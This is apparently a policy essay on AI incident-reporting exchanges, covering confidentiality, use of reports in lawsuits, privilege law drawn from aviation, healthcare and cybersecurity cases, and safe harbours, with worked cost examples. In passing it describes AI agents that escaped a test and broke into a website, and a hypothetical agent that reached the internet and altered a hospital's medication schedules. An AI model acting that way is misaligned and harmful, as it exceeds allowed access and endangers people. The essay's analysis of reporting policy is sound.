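Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making their lessons public. Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. He wants the lessons made public because people outside any membership list also build AI systems, and their accidents can harm members too.

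This seems to conflict with limiting access to contributors. If the lessons are public, a silent company gets them for nothing. The game shows how far an exchange can go. Suppose that members see full reports worth 5 and that published lessons are worth *L* to everybody else. A member that shares at a cost of *c* gets 5 − *c*, and one that leaves gets *L*, so members stay as long as

*L* < 5 − *c*

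With a cost of 3, the public lessons can account for less than 2 of the 5. If strict confidentiality cuts the cost to 1, they can account for almost 4. An exchange can therefore publish more if it protects the reports better.

Confidentiality is hard to maintain among so few companies. NASA can publish a pilot's mistake without revealing who made it because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. If an exchange of six developers publishes an account of agents that escaped a test and broke into a website, the other five will probably guess which company it was. Analysts could wait until several companies have reported a similar failure and describe them together, or publish only the remedy, such as a check that a test machine has no open connection. Neither method suits an urgent danger, when the exchange should warn everyone at once and accept that some readers will identify the company.

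The SAFE draft would instead have companies publish preliminary facts themselves within 30 days. This helps accountability but removes much of the protection that makes people candid. It would make more sense to reserve public reports for events that affected outsiders, who have a claim to know what happened, and to leave the company's name out of anything published about a near miss.

Affected organisations may also want confidentiality. OpenAI lets organisations affected by its agents decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes a general account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. An exchange could do the same, since the name of a hospital or ministry rarely adds to what others can learn from an incident.

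Governments could help spread the lessons without running the exchange. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot in which interested countries would agree on common incident categories and then work out how to exchange information securely. He wanted it to include near misses that no law requires anyone to report. Governments and businesses that use AI models could contribute their own cases, so the pilot would not depend entirely on what developers chose to share.

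## Liability and the use of reports in court

An exchange can promise to keep a company's report confidential, but the promise doesn't bind a court. Early in an American lawsuit, a victim's lawyer will usually use discovery to demand anything the company wrote about what went wrong.

### How a report becomes evidence

People who sue for negligence generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a danger it could have foreseen. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer reports in March that a test machine can reach the internet and recommends closing the connection, but nobody closes it. In June an AI agent uses the same machine to reach the internet and changes medication schedules on a hospital's server, which injures several patients.

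Once the patients' lawyer has the March report, there is no need to argue about what the developer should have foreseen. The report's date shows how long the developer had to act, its list of recipients shows which managers knew, and its recommendation shows that a cheap remedy existed. If the jury decides that managers knowingly ignored the danger, it may add punitive damages to the patients' compensation to punish the company. Hoefer points out that the details most useful for preventing the next incident could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

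In July the developer has to decide whether to send the authorities a full account that mentions the March warning. The patients are claiming $50 million. They have a 20% chance of winning if the developer keeps quiet, because they may never find the warning, and a 60% chance if they get the account. The claim therefore costs the developer, on average,

- 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million without the report
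- 0.6 × $50 million = $30 million with it

so reporting costs $20 million in expectation. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer that compared only these two figures would keep quiet even if it were certain to be fined.

If the developer says nothing and the patients find the evidence anyway, the developer would lose the extra $20 million and also pay the fine. The sums are the same as in the earlier example of a fine, so reporting is again cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 95%.

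These chances are invented, and candour doesn't always lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the care had been poor. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that the monthly rate of new lawsuits had fallen by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. The hospitals also offered patients money, which a report to a government agency doesn't do.

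### Shielding the report but not the facts

A law could bar the patients from using the developer's report but let them use all other evidence, including the agent's logs, internal emails and the engineers' testimony. Suppose this gives them a 30% chance of winning. The claim would then cost the developer $15 million on average, so reporting would add $5 million instead of $20 million. Staying silent would cost the same as before, because the law protects only what a company reports. Reporting would therefore be cheaper than staying silent if the chance of discovery were above about 24%.

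Whether the shield helps the patients depends on what the developer would have done without it. If it would have reported anyway, their expected award falls from $30 million to $15 million. If it would have kept quiet, their expected award rises from $10 million to $15 million. Let *r* be the share of developers that report without a shield and *s* the share that report with one. Leaving aside concealed events that come to light, the average award in millions of dollars is

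- 10 + 20*r* without a shield
- 10 + 5*s* with one

so victims come out ahead only if *s* is more than four times *r*. That is a demanding test. When Denmark protected its air traffic controllers, reports of losses of separation roughly tripled. But the sum counts only people who have already been hurt. If other developers read the report and close similar connections, some future patients will never need to sue.

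### What the legal tools cover

Lawmakers have several ways to protect reports, and most of them do less in court than their names suggest.

| Tool | Who gets protection | From whom | What victims can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-safety privilege (2005) | Health care providers and the bodies that receive their reports | Opponents in lawsuits, and most regulators and prosecutors | Medical records, witnesses, documents kept for other purposes |
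| Cybersecurity sharing act (2015) | Companies that share signs of an attack in the prescribed way | People who would sue over the sharing; regulators; public-records requesters | A claim over the breach itself, and the company's own files |
| Limit on a regulator's use | Whoever reports | The agencies that the rule names | Normally everything |
| Public-records exemption | Whoever reports | Journalists, rivals and the public | Anything that discovery can reach |
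| Safe harbour | A company that meets the conditions | Depends on the law: regulators, plaintiffs or both | Anything from full damages to nothing |

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 goes furthest in keeping reports out of court. A hospital can send accounts and analyses of mistakes to a patient safety organisation, a body that the federal government lists for this purpose, and the material is then privileged in federal and state courts. In a criminal case, a judge can release it only after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime and that prosecutors can't reasonably get that evidence elsewhere. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital can't keep the record out of court by sending the organisation a copy.

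This privilege might not extend to compulsory reports. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use the act to withhold reports that state law required them to make. Under a similar act for AI, a developer might get protection for a voluntary report of a near miss but not for a report that a state requires.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical signs of an attack, such as the method an intruder used. It might cover a description of how an agent got into a server, but probably not an admission that the developer left a test machine connected. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025 and then renewed it for months at a time, so a developer should check that it is in force before relying on it.

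A 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure comes closest to protecting the report while leaving the underlying facts available to litigants. The law provides for compulsory reports, but agencies generally can't take enforcement action based solely on what a company tells them in its report. Neither the report nor a draft written only to prepare it can be used as evidence in court, but all other records remain open to discovery. Lawmakers can therefore make a report both compulsory and privileged in the same law.

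Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, according to the notice in NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway* (2007). But the board's regulations let victims use its investigators' factual reports, so a jury can learn what happened without hearing the board's opinion of the cause.

Some safe harbours do not depend on candour. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. A company can qualify without disclosing any near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for this kind of certification.

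### Two airline crashes, two answers

American courts have disagreed about whether a safety report is privileged when no statute settles the question. Both main cases concern reports to ASAP, the joint programme of airlines, unions and the FAA.

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The victims' families asked for 23 documents from the airline's early version of ASAP, and American refused to hand them over. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida first rejected the airline's main argument, that the documents were protected as "self-critical analysis". Some courts recognize this protection, but the judge thought it covered only in-house reviews, and these reports also went to the FAA and the union.

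He then created a new privilege. If pilots stopped writing reports for fear of lawsuits, he reasoned, the next set of families would have nothing to demand, so denying the privilege would gain victims very little. The families had three objections:

- Pilots would report anyway, to avoid punishment by the FAA. The judge replied that they also reported hazards for which nobody would have punished them.
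- The court could keep the documents sealed and remove the pilots' names. He thought pilots would still write less candidly if they expected an opponent in a lawsuit to read their reports.
- Airlines could put every warning into ASAP, and victims would never be able to prove that the airline had known of a danger. He called this concern legitimate but presumed that serious errors also left records elsewhere.

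The third objection is the strongest, and the judge partly conceded it. He noted that earlier reports might show that American Airlines knew of hazards in flying into Cali, so he made the privilege qualified. The families could overcome it by explaining in detail why they needed the documents and could not get the information elsewhere. This is hard to do for documents that nobody on their side has read. The judge offered to read them privately if the families made a persuasive case.

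The evidence for the privilege was thin. The judge relied on sworn statements from an airline manager, the head of a safety foundation and a manager at a pilots' association, who all predicted that reporting would suffer without it. Their predictions were untested, because no court had yet let plaintiffs use such reports.

In August 2006, a Comair jet crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) summarises a ruling in the litigation that followed. Comair admitted that Congress had created no privilege for ASAP reports, but asked the court to read one into a statute that limits what the FAA may release. It argued that the programme would otherwise "wither and die". The court told Comair to take this argument to Congress or the FAA. It held that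 the statute was meant to prevent release to the general public, not to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order. The court declined to follow the Cali ruling, partly because the FAA had since issued a regulation that expressly allowed disclosure by court order.

Comair handed over the reports the following month, according to AIN (2008). John Prater, the pilots' union leader, said he knew of no earlier liability case that had used an ASAP report and warned that the ruling could destroy the programme nationwide. The judge had compared Comair's similar warnings to "cymbals banging together very loudly", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008).

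In 2009 the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, ruled that a jury could see four reports that the crew of the crashed plane had filed before the accident. The plaintiffs wanted to use them to prove that Comair already knew about gaps in its training and mistakes by these two pilots. In one report, the first officer had written that crews needed more vigilance at the end of a long trip. The judge admitted these formal safety reports, but in the same order he excluded pilots' informal comments on a union web board in their existing form because they were hearsay.

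*The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation*, an article from the plaintiffs' side, puts the jury's award in the only Lexington death case to go to trial at $7.1 million. The verdict doesn't show how much the reports contributed to it.

ASAP is still running, and Congress has since made it easier for reports to qualify. This counts against the airlines' prediction that the programme would wither, although pilots may now leave out details, and nobody can count those omissions. The Flight Safety Foundation had asked legislators for a qualified exception from discovery, like the one for cockpit voice recordings. In 2012 Congress exempted the reports from public-records requests to the FAA but gave them no privilege in court.

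ASAP's survival offers only weak reassurance about AI incident reporting. A pilot who reports gains protection from the FAA, while the airline bears the cost of any lawsuit. An AI developer that reports to a government must pay any damages itself, so it has much more reason to hold back.

### What lawyers did to cyber investigations

Cybersecurity offers better evidence of how companies behave when they both write the report and face the lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others, conducted between 2020 and 2022.

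After a security breach, American companies often let an outside lawyer run the investigation and hire the technical experts. This can shield the investigation's findings because courts protect confidential communications made to get legal advice and documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. But the protection is uncertain. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report, and many lawyers responded by not having reports written. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of their cases produced a report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterward.

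The reports that are written contain less detail. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations, because a client that carried out only three of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, because staff leave, lawyers garble technical points, and a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is too long to read aloud. Without written recommendations, a security manager also has no document to show the board when asking for money for repairs.

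Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had good defences and had been unlucky. When the findings were very bad, some preferred not to put them in writing. Companies therefore have the poorest records of the failures they most need to learn from.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is across the industry. They also left out in-house general counsel, so they spoke to few people with a reason to defend written reports inside the breached companies. The effect has limits, too. Most interviewees thought that companies still ran security tests before a breach, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would find the results. Lawyers mainly toned down the language used to report those results.

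Privilege rules make the problem worse by giving more protection to reports that record fewer lessons and reach fewer people. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 case in which a court refused to protect a law firm's breach report because the firm's real aim had been to get cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice. A lawyers' briefing on JD Supra warns that technical findings and recommendations make a report look like an ordinary business document, and that sharing it widely can forfeit the protection.

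Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping a company's response to an incident confidential, whether or not a lawyer ran it, and in return requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Victims would lose access to the investigators' frank advice but gain facts that companies can now avoid recording.

### What protects an AI developer now

Existing AI laws protect reports mainly from public disclosure. California exempts them from public-records requests but doesn't make them privileged, and officials can still pass them to federal agencies. The state's Office of Emergency Services would refuse a resident's request for a report, but a plaintiff could demand the developer's copy in discovery. The Lexington court drew the same distinction between the public and litigants. New York's RAISE Act doesn't make reports privileged either.

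The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule covers only officials, so it doesn't prevent a court from ordering a developer to disclose its files. European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones, but new product-liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and let a person with a plausible injury claim ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

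The federal practices of October 2026 call for more records but give them no legal protection. The records include an after-action report and evidence such as model checkpoints, reasoning traces and blocked actions. The practices also advise developers to share timelines and transcripts with affected organisations. A National Law Review article notes that the practices do not address privilege, and suggests having counsel direct investigations where appropriate. It also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care, although they are voluntary.

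A plaintiff may use a developer's after-action report against it, but if the developer doesn't write one, the plaintiff can argue that it ignored the government's advice. The obvious solution is to have lawyers run the investigation so that legal privilege protects the findings, but this could lead to the same oral briefings and missing recommendations as in cybersecurity. The developer may also lose that protection if it shares the findings with an affected hospital.

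Regulators are a more immediate concern than juries. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can compel companies to produce documents, and no AI law stops it from demanding a report that a developer wrote for someone else. A company under investigation will probably have a lawyer read every incident report first, which takes time and removes detail.

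Unlike a breached company, an AI developer may have logs that record each step an agent took, so a plaintiff who can't use the report may still be able to reconstruct the event. But the plaintiff's lawyer has to know which logs to request. Anthropic had 141,000 test transcripts to search in July, and a lawyer without the report might never find the right one. If reports are shielded from use in court, they should therefore come with a short open statement that identifies the run, the time and the systems the agent reached.

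### Whether safe harbours buy candour at too high a price

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. Like a fine, a bond can penalize a developer for withholding information only if somebody finds out.

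The case for protecting reports from use in court is that without protection there is often no report at all. The cyber interviews suggest that a frank report is unlikely to be written if victims can use it, yet critics tend to compare protected reports with reports of that kind. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and staff of AI developers, think AI companies will bury findings for the same reason. They ask governments to change liability and discovery rules so that companies gain from learning from their findings rather than burying them.

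The argument against legal protection for reports is that some people will lose claims they would have won. Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. Liability matters more in AI than in aviation, where a separate regulator inspects airlines and can ground them. If an AI developer could escape damages by filing a report, few outsiders could still make it pay for the harm.

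A badly designed safe harbour could also reward late confession. A developer could keep quiet about an incident for a year and report it only after hearing that a journalist was about to publish. American antitrust enforcers faced this problem with their leniency programme, under which a company that confesses to price-fixing can avoid prosecution. Since 2022 they have required companies to report promptly after discovering the offence and to do their best to repair the harm.

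### Testing the compromises

One compromise is to protect reports only if they are prompt and complete and the company then fixes the problem. Each condition causes some trouble when applied to real or invented cases.

The 2026 disclosures suggest what "prompt" could mean. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Australia about the Medicare breach. With a limit of 15 days from detection, Anthropic would qualify for protection and OpenAI would not. But that limit would not count the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip. A developer that hardly monitored its agents could find an event a year late, report it the next day and keep its protection. The condition should therefore also require that the developer met a minimum standard of monitoring when the event occurred.

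"Complete" is more dangerous, because a court would judge it years later with the benefit of hindsight. Suppose the developer in the medication case thinks there is only a 50% chance that the court will accept its report as complete. Reporting then costs, on average,

0.5 × $5 million + 0.5 × $20 million = $12.5 million

and the chance of discovery has to be above 60%, not 24%, before reporting is cheaper. Uncertain protection is what made cyber lawyers stop commissioning reports. An agency could reduce the doubt by confirming in writing that a report qualifies, much as NASA returns a stamped strip to a pilot. The company should lose protection only if it knowingly left something out, and should be free to correct honest mistakes.

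The condition about a fix is the most valuable, because it can address the Cali families' worry about proving what the airline knew. A report could lose its legal protection if the developer fails to make the repair. In the medication case, nobody acted on the March warning, so the patients could use it to show that managers had known. If the developer had closed the connection in April and an agent had later got out by another route, the warning would stay out of court. A developer would then have reason to fear only the reports it had ignored. The developer and the agency should agree on which repairs count, so that an engineer can suggest nine ideas without obliging the developer to carry out all of them.

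A different compromise lets victims use the report but reduces what the company pays. A 2004 antitrust law does this for companies that confess to price-fixing. Victims normally collect three times their losses, but a confessing company that helps them with their case owes only the losses it caused.

Suppose the patients' $50 million consists of $20 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, and that a developer that reports promptly does not have to pay the punitive damages. The table compares this rule with the others, in millions of dollars.

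| Rule | Patients' chance of winning | Expected cost of the claim | Extra cost of reporting | Expected compensation, without punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps quiet and nobody finds out | 20% | 10 | – | 4 |
| Patients can use the report | 60% | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Patients can use the facts but not the report | 30% | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Patients can use the report, but get no punitive damages | 60% | 12 | 2 | 12 |

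On these numbers, the last rule is better for the developer than the evidence shield and doubles the patients' expected compensation, but it gives up punishment. It also depends on a large threat of punitive damages, which many countries don't allow and American juries award in only a small share of cases. If the whole claim were for $20 million in compensation, reporting would still raise the claim's expected cost to the developer from $4 million to $12 million, and the rule would not offset any of that increase.

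Insurers could help close that remaining gap. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give developers a financial reason to write one. However, cyber insurers have often sent customers straight to the lawyers who discourage reports, so they would have to change that practice first.

Limiting punitive damages suits cases where an agent has harmed someone, because it keeps compensation available and gives victims the best evidence. An evidence shield that lasts as long as the developer makes the agreed repairs suits events that harmed nobody, because it takes away very little when there is no victim to compensate. GovAI's pilot could therefore start with near misses. Independent auditors could compare the reports with a sample of the developer's logs from before and after protection began, to see whether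 the developer had become more candid or had just moved embarrassing documents into the protected channel.
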